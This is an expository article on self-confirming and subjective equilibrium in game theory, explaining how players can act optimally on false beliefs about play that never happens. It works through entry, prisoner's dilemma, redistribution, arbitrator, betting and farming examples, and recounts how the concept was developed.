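# Self-confirming and subjective equilibria in repeated strategic interaction

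## Games, strategies and what Nash equilibrium assumes about beliefs

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on other people's choices as well as their own. Its best-known concept is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, in which nobody could do better by changing their own behaviour while everyone else keeps to theirs. Economists apply it to subjects such as auctions, price competition and trade agreements. The definition makes the strong, easily overlooked assumption that every player is right about what the others would do, even in situations that never come up. Since the early 1990s game theorists have developed concepts that relax this assumption. The main ones are self-confirming equilibrium, in which players have to be right only about what actually happens when they play, and subjective equilibrium, a related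 idea for people who face the same opponents repeatedly.

### The L/R game

Player 1 moves first and chooses L or R. If he chooses L, the game ends with payoffs (2,2), where player 1's payoff is listed first. If he chooses R, player 2 sees this and chooses either u, which gives (3,1), or d, which gives (0,0).

Suppose player 1 is a shopkeeper who might open a branch in a rival's town. L means staying out, u means the rival tolerates the new branch, and d means a price war that ruins them both. According to Slantchev (2008), *Game Theory*, Reinhard Selten introduced this game in 1965 to argue that some Nash equilibria are more reasonable than others. The labels here come from Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*.

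Game theorists draw such a game as a tree, with a node wherever a player moves, a branch for each available action and payoffs at the ends. Players do not always know which node they are at. A poker player who bets without seeing the other hands could be at any of many nodes. The nodes that a player cannot tell apart make up one information set, and the player must act the same way at all of them. In the L/R game every information set is a single node, because player 2 moves only after R and knows it. A tree can also represent simultaneous moves. One player is drawn as moving first, and the other player's nodes all belong to one information set, because that player does not know the first player's move. The same tree applies if the second player moves later but without seeing the first move.

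A strategy specifies a player's action at every information set where that player might have to move. Player 2 therefore has a strategy, u or d, even if she never gets a turn because player 1 chooses L. Without player 2's strategy, we could not work out the payoff player 1 would have received from R, and so could not tell whether L was a good choice.

The path of play is the part of the tree that the players reach, or reach with positive probability if they randomise. Everything else is off the path. When player 1 chooses L, player 2's information set is off the path, and her plan, whether u or d, does not affect the path. An observer who saw L in a thousand plays of this game would learn nothing about her plan.

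Players may also randomise, which game theorists call playing a mixed strategy. Matching pennies, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), shows why. Two people each show a coin. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so anyone whose choice is predictable loses. When chance is involved, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability.

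### Two equilibrium outcomes and one threat

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against given strategies of the others. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an equilibrium point as a list of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest. He also proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium point if players may randomise. One can find the equilibrium points of the L/R game by going through a table.

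| | Player 2 plans u | Player 2 plans d |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses L | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 chooses R | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The pair (R,u) is a Nash equilibrium because player 1's payoff would drop from 3 to 2 if he switched to L, and player 2's from 1 to 0 if she switched to d. The pair (L,d) is also a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 would get 0 instead of 2 if he switched to R, and player 2 gets 2 whatever she plans, since she never moves. The pair (L,u) fails because player 1 would get 3 instead of 2 by switching to R, and (R,d) fails because either player would gain by switching.

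The profile (L,d) is odd because player 2 threatens to answer R in a way that would lower her own payoff by 1. The threat keeps player 1 at L, the outcome player 2 likes best, so she loses nothing because she never has to carry it out.

Player 1 does not have to be certain of the threat for it to work. Let p be the probability he puts on d. Then R has an expected payoff of 3(1 − p) + 0·p = 3 − 3p, while L pays 2 for sure. L is at least as good when 3 − 3p ≤ 2, which means

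p ≥ 1/3.

By choosing R, player 1 risks losing 2 to gain 1, so he wants odds of at least two to one that player 2 will choose u. So in equilibrium player 1 can choose L while player 2 plans to play d with any probability from 1/3 to 1. Player 1 cannot randomise in equilibrium, because if he chose R with any positive probability, player 2's only best response would be u, and player 1 would then do better to choose R every time. The game therefore ends at either (2,2) or (3,1) in every equilibrium.

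The number p can stand for two things. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) treats it as player 1's uncertainty about player 2's plan, which is definite, so player 2 need not toss a coin. Alternatively, p can be a share of a population in which one third of the people who might be player 2 would always answer R with d, and the rest would always answer with u. Player 1's calculation is the same in both cases.

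### Subgame perfection

Selten's remedy was to require sensible behaviour off the path as well. A subgame starts at a single node that the player moving there can identify, and contains everything after it in the tree. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, whether or not play reaches it. In the L/R game, the subgame after R is a single decision by player 2, who gets 1 from u and 0 from d, so she must plan u. Player 1 expects this and chooses R. This leaves only (R,u) and rules out every equilibrium with L, including those in which player 2 randomises.

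Working back from the end of the tree in this way has limits that matter for what follows. A decade later, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten conceded that his definition did not remove every difficulty with unreached parts of a game. Slantchev gives an example in which player 1 can either end the game or make one of two moves that player 2 cannot tell apart. One of player 2's replies is better for her after either move, but an equilibrium in which she threatens the worse reply is still subgame perfect, because no subgame starts at her information set.

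A more basic difficulty is how player 1 can know what player 2 would do. As Dekel and colleagues note, the threat lacks credibility *if* player 1 knows her payoffs. Suppose he doesn't, and thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that this rival would enjoy a price war. Then L is a good choice, and an analyst who applied subgame perfection to the game with the payoffs above would wrongly predict R. In *Whither Game Theory?*, Fudenberg and Levine (2016) make the general objection that a little uncertainty about payoffs can be enough to undo the prediction. They add that in larger games subgame perfection can require players to forecast how others would coordinate in situations nobody has seen.

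### Optimal action and correct beliefs

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others' strategies, and those beliefs are correct. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) defines the concept this way. Because a strategy is a full plan, the beliefs must be correct across the whole game tree. In (L,d), player 1 correctly believes that player 2 would answer R with d, since that is her plan, even if it is a poor one.

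Suppose instead that player 2 would play u, while player 1 still believes she would play d and so chooses L. Each player is doing the best they can given their beliefs, and the path of play is the same as before. But player 1's belief is false, and (L,u) is not a Nash equilibrium. He will not discover his mistake by playing the game, because only R would reveal her plan, and his belief keeps him from choosing it.

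Players can therefore act optimally on incorrect beliefs, and good reasoning alone does not guarantee correct ones. Aumann and Brandenburger observe that if every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows the strategies the others have chosen, then the choices form a Nash equilibrium. This follows directly from the definition, but knowing the others' strategies is a demanding condition. Players cannot always get this knowledge from rationality, even if all are rational, all know this, all know that all know it, and so on. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, show that this assumption leads to rationalizability, a weaker concept. Roughly, each player's choice must make sense given some defensible guess about the others, but the guesses need not agree with one another or with the facts. Two drivers on an empty road may both be rational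 and still collide if one expects everybody to keep left and the other expects everybody to keep right.

Most economists therefore look to experience. Fudenberg and Levine (2016) report that first-round choices in laboratory games usually do not resemble a Nash equilibrium, but that in many games play moves towards one as subjects repeat the game and see the results. However, people see only what happened, not what would have happened if they had played differently. Self-confirming and subjective equilibrium therefore relax the condition that beliefs are correct, while keeping the condition that actions are optimal. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993), beliefs must be correct along the path of play but may be wrong anywhere else.

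### Two meanings of "repeated"

Learning requires that a game take place more than once, and here the literature uses similar words for two quite different situations.

In one setting, random matching in a large population, chance pairs up strangers each period to play the L/R game once. Someone in the role of player 1 meets a new player 2 each time and may gradually learn what player 2s tend to do. If the population is large enough, he has no reason to give up payoff today to influence an opponent's later behaviour. As Fudenberg and Levine explain in the 2009 survey, he is unlikely to meet the same opponent again for a long time, or even to meet someone who has played someone who played her. He can therefore treat each encounter as a separate game, carrying over only what he has learned.

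The other is a repeated game in the strict sense, in which the same players meet again and again and care about the future. A strategy must now specify an action after every possible history of earlier rounds, so players can reward and punish each other for past actions. Game theorists model the trade-off between present and future payoffs with a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff today, a payoff two rounds ahead is worth δ² times as much, and so on. A payoff of 1 in every round forever is therefore worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). One can read δ as patience, or as the probability that there will be another round.

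The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time between cooperating (C) and defecting (D).

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single encounter, D is better whatever the other player does. It yields 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Both players therefore defect and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by cooperating. Randomly matching players in each round doesn't change this, because players cannot retaliate against someone who defected on them earlier.

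Cooperation becomes possible when the same two players meet repeatedly with no known last round. Suppose each follows the "grim trigger" strategy, which is to cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. Cooperating throughout yields 3/(1 − δ). Defecting yields 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 1/2, so a pair of grim triggers is a Nash equilibrium if both players are patient enough. It is also an equilibrium for both players to always defect, whatever the value of δ, so whether they cooperate depends largely on what each expects of the other.

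Those expectations mostly concern things that never happen. Suppose a player is unsure whether her partner is a grim trigger or a soft touch who would cooperate no matter what, and let q be the probability she puts on the grim trigger. Permanent defection would earn her, on average per round, 5 − 4δ against the grim trigger and 5 against the soft touch. Cooperation earns her 3 against either. She cooperates as long as q(5 − 4δ) + (1 − q)5 ≤ 3, which means q ≥ 1/(2δ). With δ = 0.9 the threshold is 5/9. Like the 1/3 in the L/R game, this is a probability attached to a punishment that lies off the path. If both players keep cooperating, her partner could be a soft touch and she would never find out.

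## Self-confirming equilibrium and the beliefs it leaves untested

A shopkeeper who stays out of his rival's town because he wrongly expects a price war is in a self-confirming equilibrium. As Fudenberg and Levine explained in 1993, such a belief is "self-confirming" only in the weak sense that it does not conflict with the evidence. The shopkeeper has no evidence that entering would start a price war, but because he stays out, he sees none against it either.

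### What a belief is and when it is correct

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives the exact account of beliefs that the formal definition needs, for games in which every information set is a single node. The same conditions work when information sets are larger.

A behaviour strategy πⱼ for player j specifies the probabilities πⱼ(h) with which j chooses among the available actions at each information set h where j moves. The symbol π₋ᵢ denotes the behaviour strategies of everyone except player i. Player i's belief μᵢ is a probability measure over the possible π₋ᵢ.

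In the L/R game player 2 has only one information set, so her behaviour strategy is a single number t, the probability that she answers R with d. This number can also be the share of rivals who would start a price war. Player 1's belief is a distribution over t, and its mean is p, the probability he puts on a price war.

Two shopkeepers can have the same p and different beliefs. Suppose one is sure that exactly half of all rivals would start a price war. The other thinks either all or none of them would, with equal probability. Both expect 1.5 from opening a branch, so both stay out and take 2. But if they opened branches in a hundred towns, the first would expect about fifty price wars, and the second would expect either none or a hundred.

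Given a belief μᵢ, player i's expected payoff from a strategy sᵢ is

uᵢ(sᵢ, μᵢ) = Σ_z uᵢ(z) ∫ p(z | sᵢ, π₋ᵢ) μᵢ(dπ₋ᵢ).

Here z runs over the end points of the tree, uᵢ(z) is player i's payoff at z, and p(z | sᵢ, π₋ᵢ) is the probability of reaching z when i plays sᵢ and the others play π₋ᵢ. The integral averages this probability over i's beliefs about how the others play.

Now let σ be the strategies that the players really use, and let π̂ⱼ(h) be the probabilities with which j really acts at h. Player i's belief is correct at h if

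μᵢ({π₋ᵢ : πⱼ(h) = π̂ⱼ(h)}) = 1.

In other words, i is certain of the true probabilities at h. If half of all rivals would start a price war, both shopkeepers have the right average, but only the first's belief is correct at player 2's information set. This standard is reasonable for someone with a lot of experience, who would have seen how often each reply occurs.

### Unitary and heterogeneous versions

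Let H(σ) be the information sets that play reaches with positive probability when everyone follows σ. Then σ is a unitary self-confirming equilibrium if each player i has a single belief μᵢ such that, for every strategy sᵢ that i uses with positive probability,

(a) uᵢ(sᵢ, μᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(s′ᵢ, μᵢ) for every alternative s′ᵢ, and

(b) μᵢ is correct at every h in H(σ).

The heterogeneous version allows a separate belief for each strategy in use. Let H(sᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) be the information sets that play can reach when i uses sᵢ and the others follow σ. For every sᵢ that i uses with positive probability, there must be a belief μᵢ[sᵢ] such that

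(a) uᵢ(sᵢ, μᵢ[sᵢ]) ≥ uᵢ(s′ᵢ, μᵢ[sᵢ]) for every alternative s′ᵢ, and

(b) μᵢ[sᵢ] is correct at every h in H(sᵢ, σ₋ᵢ).

Nash equilibrium keeps the single belief and condition (a), but condition (b) then applies to every information set in the tree.

| | Beliefs in each role | Where a belief must be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | one | at every information set |
| Unitary self-confirming equilibrium | one | at the information sets in H(σ) |
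| Heterogeneous self-confirming equilibrium | one for each strategy in use | at the information sets in H(sᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) |

Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, because a belief that is correct everywhere is also correct on the path. The converse fails in the L/R game, where (L,u) is self-confirming but not a Nash equilibrium. In this profile, player 1 stays out, and player 2 would respond to R with u. Condition (a) holds for player 1 if his p is at least 1/3, and condition (b) does not restrict his belief because play never reaches player 2's move. Player 2 correctly believes that he will choose L, and u is a best response because she gets 2 whatever she plans. Her plan can be anything in a self-confirming equilibrium with L, but in a Nash equilibrium with L she must plan d with a probability of at least 1/3.

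When player 1 chooses R, play reaches player 2, so his belief about her choice must be correct. She does better with u than with d, so (R,u) is the only self-confirming equilibrium in which player 1 always chooses R, just as it is the only such Nash equilibrium.

When players see each other's moves after each round, self-confirming equilibrium can differ from Nash equilibrium only if play leaves part of the game tree unreached. In a simultaneous-move game such as matching pennies, every player acts in every round, so no information set is off the path and the two concepts coincide. This is a theorem from the 1993 paper, and the lecture slides *Self-confirming equilibrium (SCE)* derive it in one line.

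The unitary and heterogeneous versions differ when many people occupy the same role, as under random matching. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, assume that each person in such a population judges the available strategies by the evidence from their own encounters.

Suppose three quarters of the shopkeepers in such a society stay out of their rivals' towns because they expect price wars. The other quarter open branches and know from experience that rivals always tolerate them. Both groups act optimally given their beliefs, and neither has seen evidence against those beliefs, so this is a heterogeneous self-confirming equilibrium. It is not a unitary one, because that would require a single belief for the whole role. Since some shopkeepers do open branches, that belief would have to be correct about rivals' replies, and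 anyone who held it would open a branch for an expected payoff of 3 rather than stay out for 2. No Nash equilibrium produces this mixture of outcomes either.

The example works only if the cautious shopkeepers don't find out how the others' new branches fared, for instance from a trade newspaper. The heterogeneous version therefore suits anonymous encounters in which people learn mainly from their own history. Fudenberg and Levine also apply it to voters, who can want the same things but hold different beliefs about a policy. They use the unitary version when a single agent, such as a national government or an international agency, fills a role.

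### From conjectures to self-confirming beliefs

Economists had the idea well before game theorists gave it this form. Battigalli (2012), in *Comportamento razionale ed equilibrio nei giochi e nelle situazioni sociali*, finds it in a 1937 essay by Friedrich Hayek, who observed that an economy may be at rest only because some people have no chance to learn facts that would change their plans. In 1973 the British economist Frank Hahn similarly defined an economy as being in equilibrium when the messages people receive from it do not lead them to revise their theories or their policies.

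Hahn (2010) applied the idea to prices in *Exercises in Conjectural Equilibrium*, which first appeared in 1977. A firm that cannot sell as much as it would like at the current price has to guess how far a different price would change its sales. Hahn called this guess a conjecture. In a conjectural equilibrium, nobody expects to gain by changing a price, given their conjectures. An economy can have such an equilibrium even when other prices would clear every market.

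Fudenberg and Levine regard Hahn's concept as a forerunner of their own, but they doubt that it explains why real prices fail to adjust. Firms and their rivals make small price changes all the time, and inflation shifts real prices even when nobody changes a price. So a firm whose price was too high would soon notice that a slightly lower one brought in more profit. False beliefs last longer where people seldom try alternatives or where small trials teach them little.

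Pierpaolo Battigalli brought the concept into game theory in his undergraduate thesis, defended at Bocconi University in July 1987. He found Nash equilibrium unsatisfactory because it seemed to describe neither the end point of learning nor the result of careful reasoning about opponents. He also argued that Hahn's "messages" could only be information generated by people's own actions, and that a rigorous version of Hahn's definition therefore had to be a game. In Battigalli's conjectural equilibrium, players best respond to their conjectures about the others, and each player's expectations about what they will observe match the true probabilities. Players must know the game tree, their own information and their own payoffs, but they need not know anyone else's payoffs.

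Battigalli's main example was an entry game that is the L/R game with 1 subtracted from every payoff. He pointed out that L can result either from player 2's irrational threat, as in the Nash equilibrium, or from player 1's mistake about a player 2 who plans sensibly, as in the conjectural equilibrium. He thought the second explanation made much more sense when player 1 does not know what player 2 wants, and suggested that equilibria with implausible threats are best understood this way.

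Levine and Fudenberg circulated their paper in 1991, two years before it appeared in print. They arrived at the concept independently, as Battigalli and Formenti (2026) confirm in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, and proposed it for much the same reasons. The definitions differ in detail. Levine and Fudenberg assumed that everyone sees the whole path of play, while Battigalli allowed players to see less. He required a single belief for each player and had in mind the same few people playing repeatedly, each concerned only with the current round. Levine and Fudenberg allowed people in the same role to hold different beliefs, and they backed their definition with a formal model of learning in large populations, which Battigalli's thesis lacked. Many authors now treat the two names as interchangeable.

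David Kreps and Fudenberg approached the same problem through learning. A 1988 draft already contained a three-player example in which a stable outcome was not a Nash equilibrium. The published version, *Learning in extensive-form games I. Self-confirming equilibria* (Fudenberg and Kreps, 1995), assumes that people forecast others' actions from the frequency of their past actions and, in the long run, choose the action with the highest expected payoff in the current round. Because people see only the path of play, they may never learn how others would act off it, and they can disagree about this indefinitely. If play settles, it does so at a self-confirming equilibrium.

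### A government that never tries lower taxes

In 2005 Alberto Alesina and George-Marios Angeletos published a model of tax policy in which voters care about both fairness and efficiency. If the state redistributes most of what people earn, investing does not pay, so people invest little and the remaining differences in pre-tax income are mostly due to luck. Voters who see this conclude that heavy redistribution is fair, and they keep voting for it. The original model has people of differing ability, a continuous range of taxes and successive generations, but Fudenberg and Levine reduce it to two decisions and a coin toss.

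The government first chooses high or low redistribution. A representative individual, who stands for the taxpayers, sees the policy and decides whether to invest. Then the individual has good or bad luck with equal probability. Under low redistribution, good luck is worth 2 and bad luck 0, while investment brings in 2 and costs 1. Someone who invests therefore expects

½ · 2 + ½ · 0 + 2 − 1 = 2,

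and someone who doesn't expects 1. Under high redistribution everyone receives 1 regardless of luck, minus the cost of any investment, which leaves 0 for those who invest and 1 for those who don't. The government's payoff equals the individual's, plus a "fairness bonus" of ½ if it has chosen high redistribution.

| | Individual invests | Individual does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| High redistribution | 0.5, 0 | 1.5, 1 |
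| Low redistribution | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The government's payoff is listed first. By backward induction, the individual invests under low redistribution, getting 2 instead of 1, and does not invest under high redistribution, getting 1 instead of 0. The government therefore gets 2 under low redistribution and 1.5 under high redistribution, so it should choose low redistribution.

But suppose the government believes that people would not invest under low redistribution either. It expects 1 from low redistribution and 1.5 from high, so it chooses high. Nobody invests, the government gets 1.5 and the individual gets 1, as the government predicted. Its belief about behaviour under high redistribution is correct, as condition (b) requires. Its belief about behaviour under low redistribution is false, but condition (b) does not apply to it because that decision lies off the path. This is a unitary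 self-confirming equilibrium, and in every round the government gets 0.5 less and the individual 1 less than they would under low redistribution.

The government does not even have to be sure of its view. Let q be the probability that it attaches to investment under low redistribution. It then expects

2q + 1 · (1 − q) = 1 + q

from that policy, and prefers high redistribution as long as 1 + q is less than 1.5, or q < ½. Any government that thinks investment less likely than not will stay where it is. More data of the same kind won't help. After a hundred years of high redistribution the officials have a hundred observations of people not investing, and could easily conclude that the population is simply not enterprising. The records fit that theory perfectly. They fit equally well the theory that people respond to incentives and that high redistribution has removed theirs.

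The game allows only two policies, but real governments could try small tax cuts and learn something from them. Fudenberg and Levine accept that a slightly less redistributive policy should reveal that output rises by more than enough to make up for the loss of fairness. They add that the effect probably arrives late and that many other things influence output in the meantime, so governments would learn slowly.

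### The same outcome as a Nash equilibrium

High redistribution with no investment is also the outcome of a Nash equilibrium. If the individual plans never to invest, whatever the policy, the government is right that low redistribution would yield a payoff of 1, and high redistribution is its best response. The individual's plan is also a best response, because not investing is better under high redistribution and the part of the plan for low redistribution is never carried out. This Nash equilibrium replaces the individual's plan in the self-confirming equilibrium with the one the government falsely believed the individual had. The same construction works for any unitary self-confirming equilibrium in a two-player game where the probabilities of chance events are known.

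The path is the same but the explanation is worse. If the government did lower redistribution, the individual would have to refuse an investment worth 1 to them. Fudenberg and Levine ask why anyone would punish the government and themselves in this way. In the L/R game, player 2 at least has a motive, since her threat keeps player 1 at the outcome she likes best. Here the threat leaves the individual with high redistribution and a payoff of 1, instead of low redistribution and a payoff of 2. And since the representative individual stands for a whole population, millions of taxpayers would all have to turn down a profitable investment, although none of them could influence policy alone.

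In the self-confirming equilibrium, no one plans anything strange. The individual would invest if it paid, and the only mistake is the government's belief about what the individual would do. This makes the equilibrium more plausible, provided the government has no other information about how the individual would respond. If it knew taxpayers' payoffs and trusted them to act accordingly, it could work out their response without trying the policy.

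### Two governments with the same payoffs

The payoffs in the table do not determine which policy lasts. Suppose the table applies equally to two countries whose governments care only about the current round. One government starts with q = 0.4. It expects 1.4 from low redistribution and 1.5 from high, so it chooses high. It then sees no evidence about q, so it keeps choosing high redistribution forever. The other starts with q = 0.6 and expects 1.6 from low redistribution, so it tries that. People invest and the government gets 2 on average. Its estimate of q rises towards the true value of 1, and it keeps the policy.

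Both governments began with a mistaken belief, and their estimates differed by only 0.2, yet one country ends up with (1.5, 1) and the other with (2, 2). The governments differ only in how they expected their people to act in a situation that had not yet arisen. Their aims, their knowledge of their own payoffs and the people they govern are the same. A more patient government might accept an expected loss of 0.1 in one round to find out how people would act, so the outcome depends on patience as well as belief.

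Someone who watches only the first country cannot tell whether its government is right that taxpayers would refuse to invest, because the record would be the same either way. Suppose a new government cuts redistribution for one term. If people plan never to invest, its payoff falls from 1.5 to 1 and it has good reason to reverse the cut. If the old belief was false, people invest, the payoff rises to 2, and the government has no reason to reverse the cut.

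## When a self-confirming outcome is not a Nash outcome

In the redistribution game, the self-confirming equilibrium and one of the Nash equilibria lead to the same outcome and differ only in how they explain it. An outcome here is the probability of reaching each end point of the tree, which is all an observer could record. Some games have self-confirming outcomes that no Nash equilibrium produces, and in those games the choice of equilibrium concept changes the prediction as well as the explanation. Fudenberg and Levine identify four ways this can happen: two players may disagree about what a third would do, a player may think opponents' choices are correlated when they aren't, people in the same role may hold different beliefs, or players may not know the odds of chance events.

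### Two partners and an arbitrator

The three-player example in Kreps and Fudenberg's 1988 draft depends on a disagreement. Dekel and colleagues give a version that fits the following story. Two business partners each earn 1 as long as neither calls in an arbitrator to wind up the firm. Partner 1 first decides whether to stay or call. If he stays, partner 2 faces the same choice. The arbitrator, player 3, learns that one of them has called but not which, and awards the firm's whole value of 3 to one partner.

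| | Partner 1 | Partner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 1 | 1 |
| Someone calls, arbitrator chooses L | 3 | 0 |
| Someone calls, arbitrator chooses R | 0 | 3 |

The arbitrator has only one information set, so the probability of L, λ, is the same whoever calls. Partner 1 expects 3λ from calling, so he stays only if 3λ ≤ 1, which means λ ≤ 1/3. Partner 2 expects 3(1 − λ), so she stays only if λ ≥ 2/3. In a Nash equilibrium both partners know the true λ. Since λ cannot satisfy both conditions, no Nash equilibrium has both partners staying.

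In every Nash equilibrium, one of the partners is certain to call, whatever the arbitrator wants. If λ is below 2/3, partner 2 calls whenever she gets the chance. If λ is 2/3 or more, partner 1 expects a payoff of at least 2 from calling, so he stays only if he is sure that partner 2 will call.

Now suppose each partner thinks the arbitrator favours the other. Partner 1 is sure of R and partner 2 is sure of L, so each expects 0 from calling and prefers to stay for 1. Nobody calls, so the arbitrator never decides and neither partner sees evidence against their belief. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, although at least one of them must be wrong. If the arbitrator would really toss a fair coin, both are wrong, and each gets 1 by staying when calling would bring 1.5 on average.

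As Fudenberg and Kreps observed, playing the game would never by itself settle the disagreement. But if the partners told each other what they expected, they would see, without calling anybody, that they could not both be right. The example is therefore most convincing for people who don't talk to each other, or who have reasons to hide what they think.

### A bet on two sisters

In the next game, Player 1 is unsure what two sisters will do. He can stay out and get 1, or he can bet on their choices. If he bets, the sisters go into separate rooms and each calls heads or tails. They win a prize if their calls match. Player 1's payoffs are as follows.

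| | Both call heads | Both call tails | Calls differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bet on heads | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Bet on a mismatch | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Player 1 is sure that the sisters have had the same habit since childhood, but he thinks it is equally likely to be heads or tails. A bet on heads or on tails is then worth 0.9 to him and a bet on a mismatch is worth nothing, so he stays out. If the habit is in fact heads, he could get 1.8 in every round by betting on heads, but the sisters make their calls only if he bets, so he never finds out.

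Staying out cannot be part of a Nash equilibrium. Let a and b be the probabilities with which the two sisters call heads. They choose independently, and in a Nash equilibrium player 1 knows both numbers. For staying out to be a best response, all three bets must be worth 1 or less:

1.8ab ≤ 1,

1.8(1 − a)(1 − b) ≤ 1,

4[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)] ≤ 1.

The last condition means the calls differ at most 1/4 of the time, so they match at least 3/4 of the time. The other two conditions limit the probability of each kind of match to 5/9. Each kind therefore has a probability of at least 3/4 − 5/9 = 7/36, and the product of the two is at least (7/36)², or about 0.038.

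But when the sisters choose independently,

ab · (1 − a)(1 − b) = a(1 − b) · b(1 − a).

The right-hand side is the product of the probabilities of the two kinds of mismatch. These probabilities add up to at most 1/4, so their product is at most 1/64, or about 0.016. The two sides cannot be equal, so at least one bet is always worth more than 1 against independent choices.

Player 1 thinks the sisters share a habit without communicating. He sees their calls as linked because he does not know which habit they share. Formally, his belief puts probability ½ on the pair of strategies (heads, heads) and ½ on (tails, tails). Game theorists call such a belief correlated. A belief is independent if learning one opponent's strategy would not change what the player believes about another's. The distinction matters even when the averages are the same. Player 1 expects each sister to call heads half the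 time, but if he treated the calls as two separate coin tosses, he would expect a mismatch half the time and value that bet at 2.

Dekel and colleagues describe a game like this, in which a player can stay out only if his beliefs about the other two are correlated. They exclude such beliefs from their own concept for simplicity. As *Self-confirming Games* (2017) points out, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky did not assume independence in their related 1994 concept. It is hard to see why one should always assume it. Strangers who grew up in the same place often share habits, and an outsider who knows this but not the habits themselves has good reason to hold correlated beliefs about them.

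Still, player 1's mistake would be cheap to correct. A single bet on heads costs him 0.1 on average compared with staying out, and it shows him the habit. If he expects to play against the same sisters again, he can then earn 1.8 in every later round. With a discount factor δ, his average payoff per round from trying the bet is

0.9(1 − δ) + 1.8δ = 0.9 + 0.9δ,

which exceeds 1 when δ is greater than 1/9. He would therefore stay out only if he cared very little about the future or did not expect to play again.

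### Farmers with different experience

The mixed society of cautious and enterprising shopkeepers showed that people in one role may hold different beliefs. Fudenberg and Levine illustrate the same point with a game in which player 1 chooses U or D, and player 2 sees the choice and answers with N, L or R. In a version with payoffs and a story added, player 1 is one of many farmers who plant either a familiar crop (D) or a new one (U), and player 2 is a merchant who offers the usual price (N), a low price (L) or a high price (R).

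The familiar crop at the usual price is worth 1 to a farmer. The new crop is worth 3 at the high price and 0 at the low one. Merchants pay the usual price for the familiar crop and the high price for the new one, because that is best for them. Farmers who plant the familiar crop have never offered a merchant the new one. A farmer who thinks the new crop would fetch the low price with probability p expects 3(1 − p) from it, and keeps planting the familiar crop if p is at least 2/3.

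Any share s of the farmers can plant the new crop in a heterogeneous self-confirming equilibrium, and the average farmer earns 1 + 2s. In a Nash equilibrium, s must be 0 or 1, for the same reason that no Nash equilibrium mixes cautious and enterprising shopkeepers.

The partners and player 1 in the betting game are wrong about choices that nobody ever makes, but merchants buy the new crop every season. If s is between 0 and 1, every information set is on the path for the village as a whole, and a statistician with all the sales records would know exactly how merchants respond. The cautious farmers' false belief survives because each of them sees only their own sales. Publishing last year's prices would correct it, whereas the partners' case has no such data to publish.

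### A coin of unknown bias

The lecture slides *Self-confirming equilibrium (SCE)*, which cover the 1993 paper, list only these three sources of difference. Fudenberg and Levine add a fourth, which can arise with only two players if they must learn the odds of chance events the same way they learn about one another.

In a variant of the partners' game, a coin whose bias neither partner knows replaces the arbitrator. If somebody calls, heads gives the firm to partner 1 and tails gives it to partner 2. The algebra is the same as before, with λ now the probability of heads. Partner 1 stays if he thinks λ is at most 1/3, and partner 2 stays if she thinks it is at least 2/3. If they hold these beliefs, neither calls, so nobody tosses the coin and neither partner sees evidence against their belief.

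Nash equilibrium rules this out because it assumes that players know the odds. In *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (2004), Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine treat chance, or Nature, much like another player, whose strategy everybody knows in a Nash equilibrium. Being wrong about the coin is then the same kind of mistake as being wrong about the arbitrator.

A disagreement about odds is harder to reconcile with Nash equilibrium than a simple error. Suppose a patient sticks to an old medicine because she believes that a new one works 20 per cent of the time, when it works 90 per cent. Her behaviour is not a Nash equilibrium under the true odds, but an economist could reproduce it by setting the success rate to 20 per cent in the model. A similar change could not reproduce the partners' behaviour, because no single value of λ would keep both of them in the firm.

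The coin matters only because the partners can avoid tossing it. Farmers learn how often it rains whatever they plant, because they cannot avoid the weather. Fudenberg and Levine report, from the 2004 paper, that when players move simultaneously and see both the actions and Nature's move after each round, the self-confirming equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria in which all players assign the same probabilities to Nature's moves.

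### When it is clear who deviated

In a two-player game with known odds, the players cannot disagree about a third player or misjudge a link between two opponents. If each role also has a single belief, none of the four sources remains, and the construction from the redistribution game yields a Nash equilibrium with the same outcome. According to Fudenberg and Levine, Battigalli proved this result in his 1987 thesis and conjectured that it would extend to games with more players. The partners' game is a counterexample, because the arbitrator would have to plan R to keep partner 1 in the firm and L to keep partner 2 in.

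This conflict disappears if the arbitrator learns which partner called. The arbitrator then has two information sets and can plan R if partner 1 calls and L if partner 2 calls. Staying is a best response to this plan for both partners, so the same outcome is now a Nash outcome.

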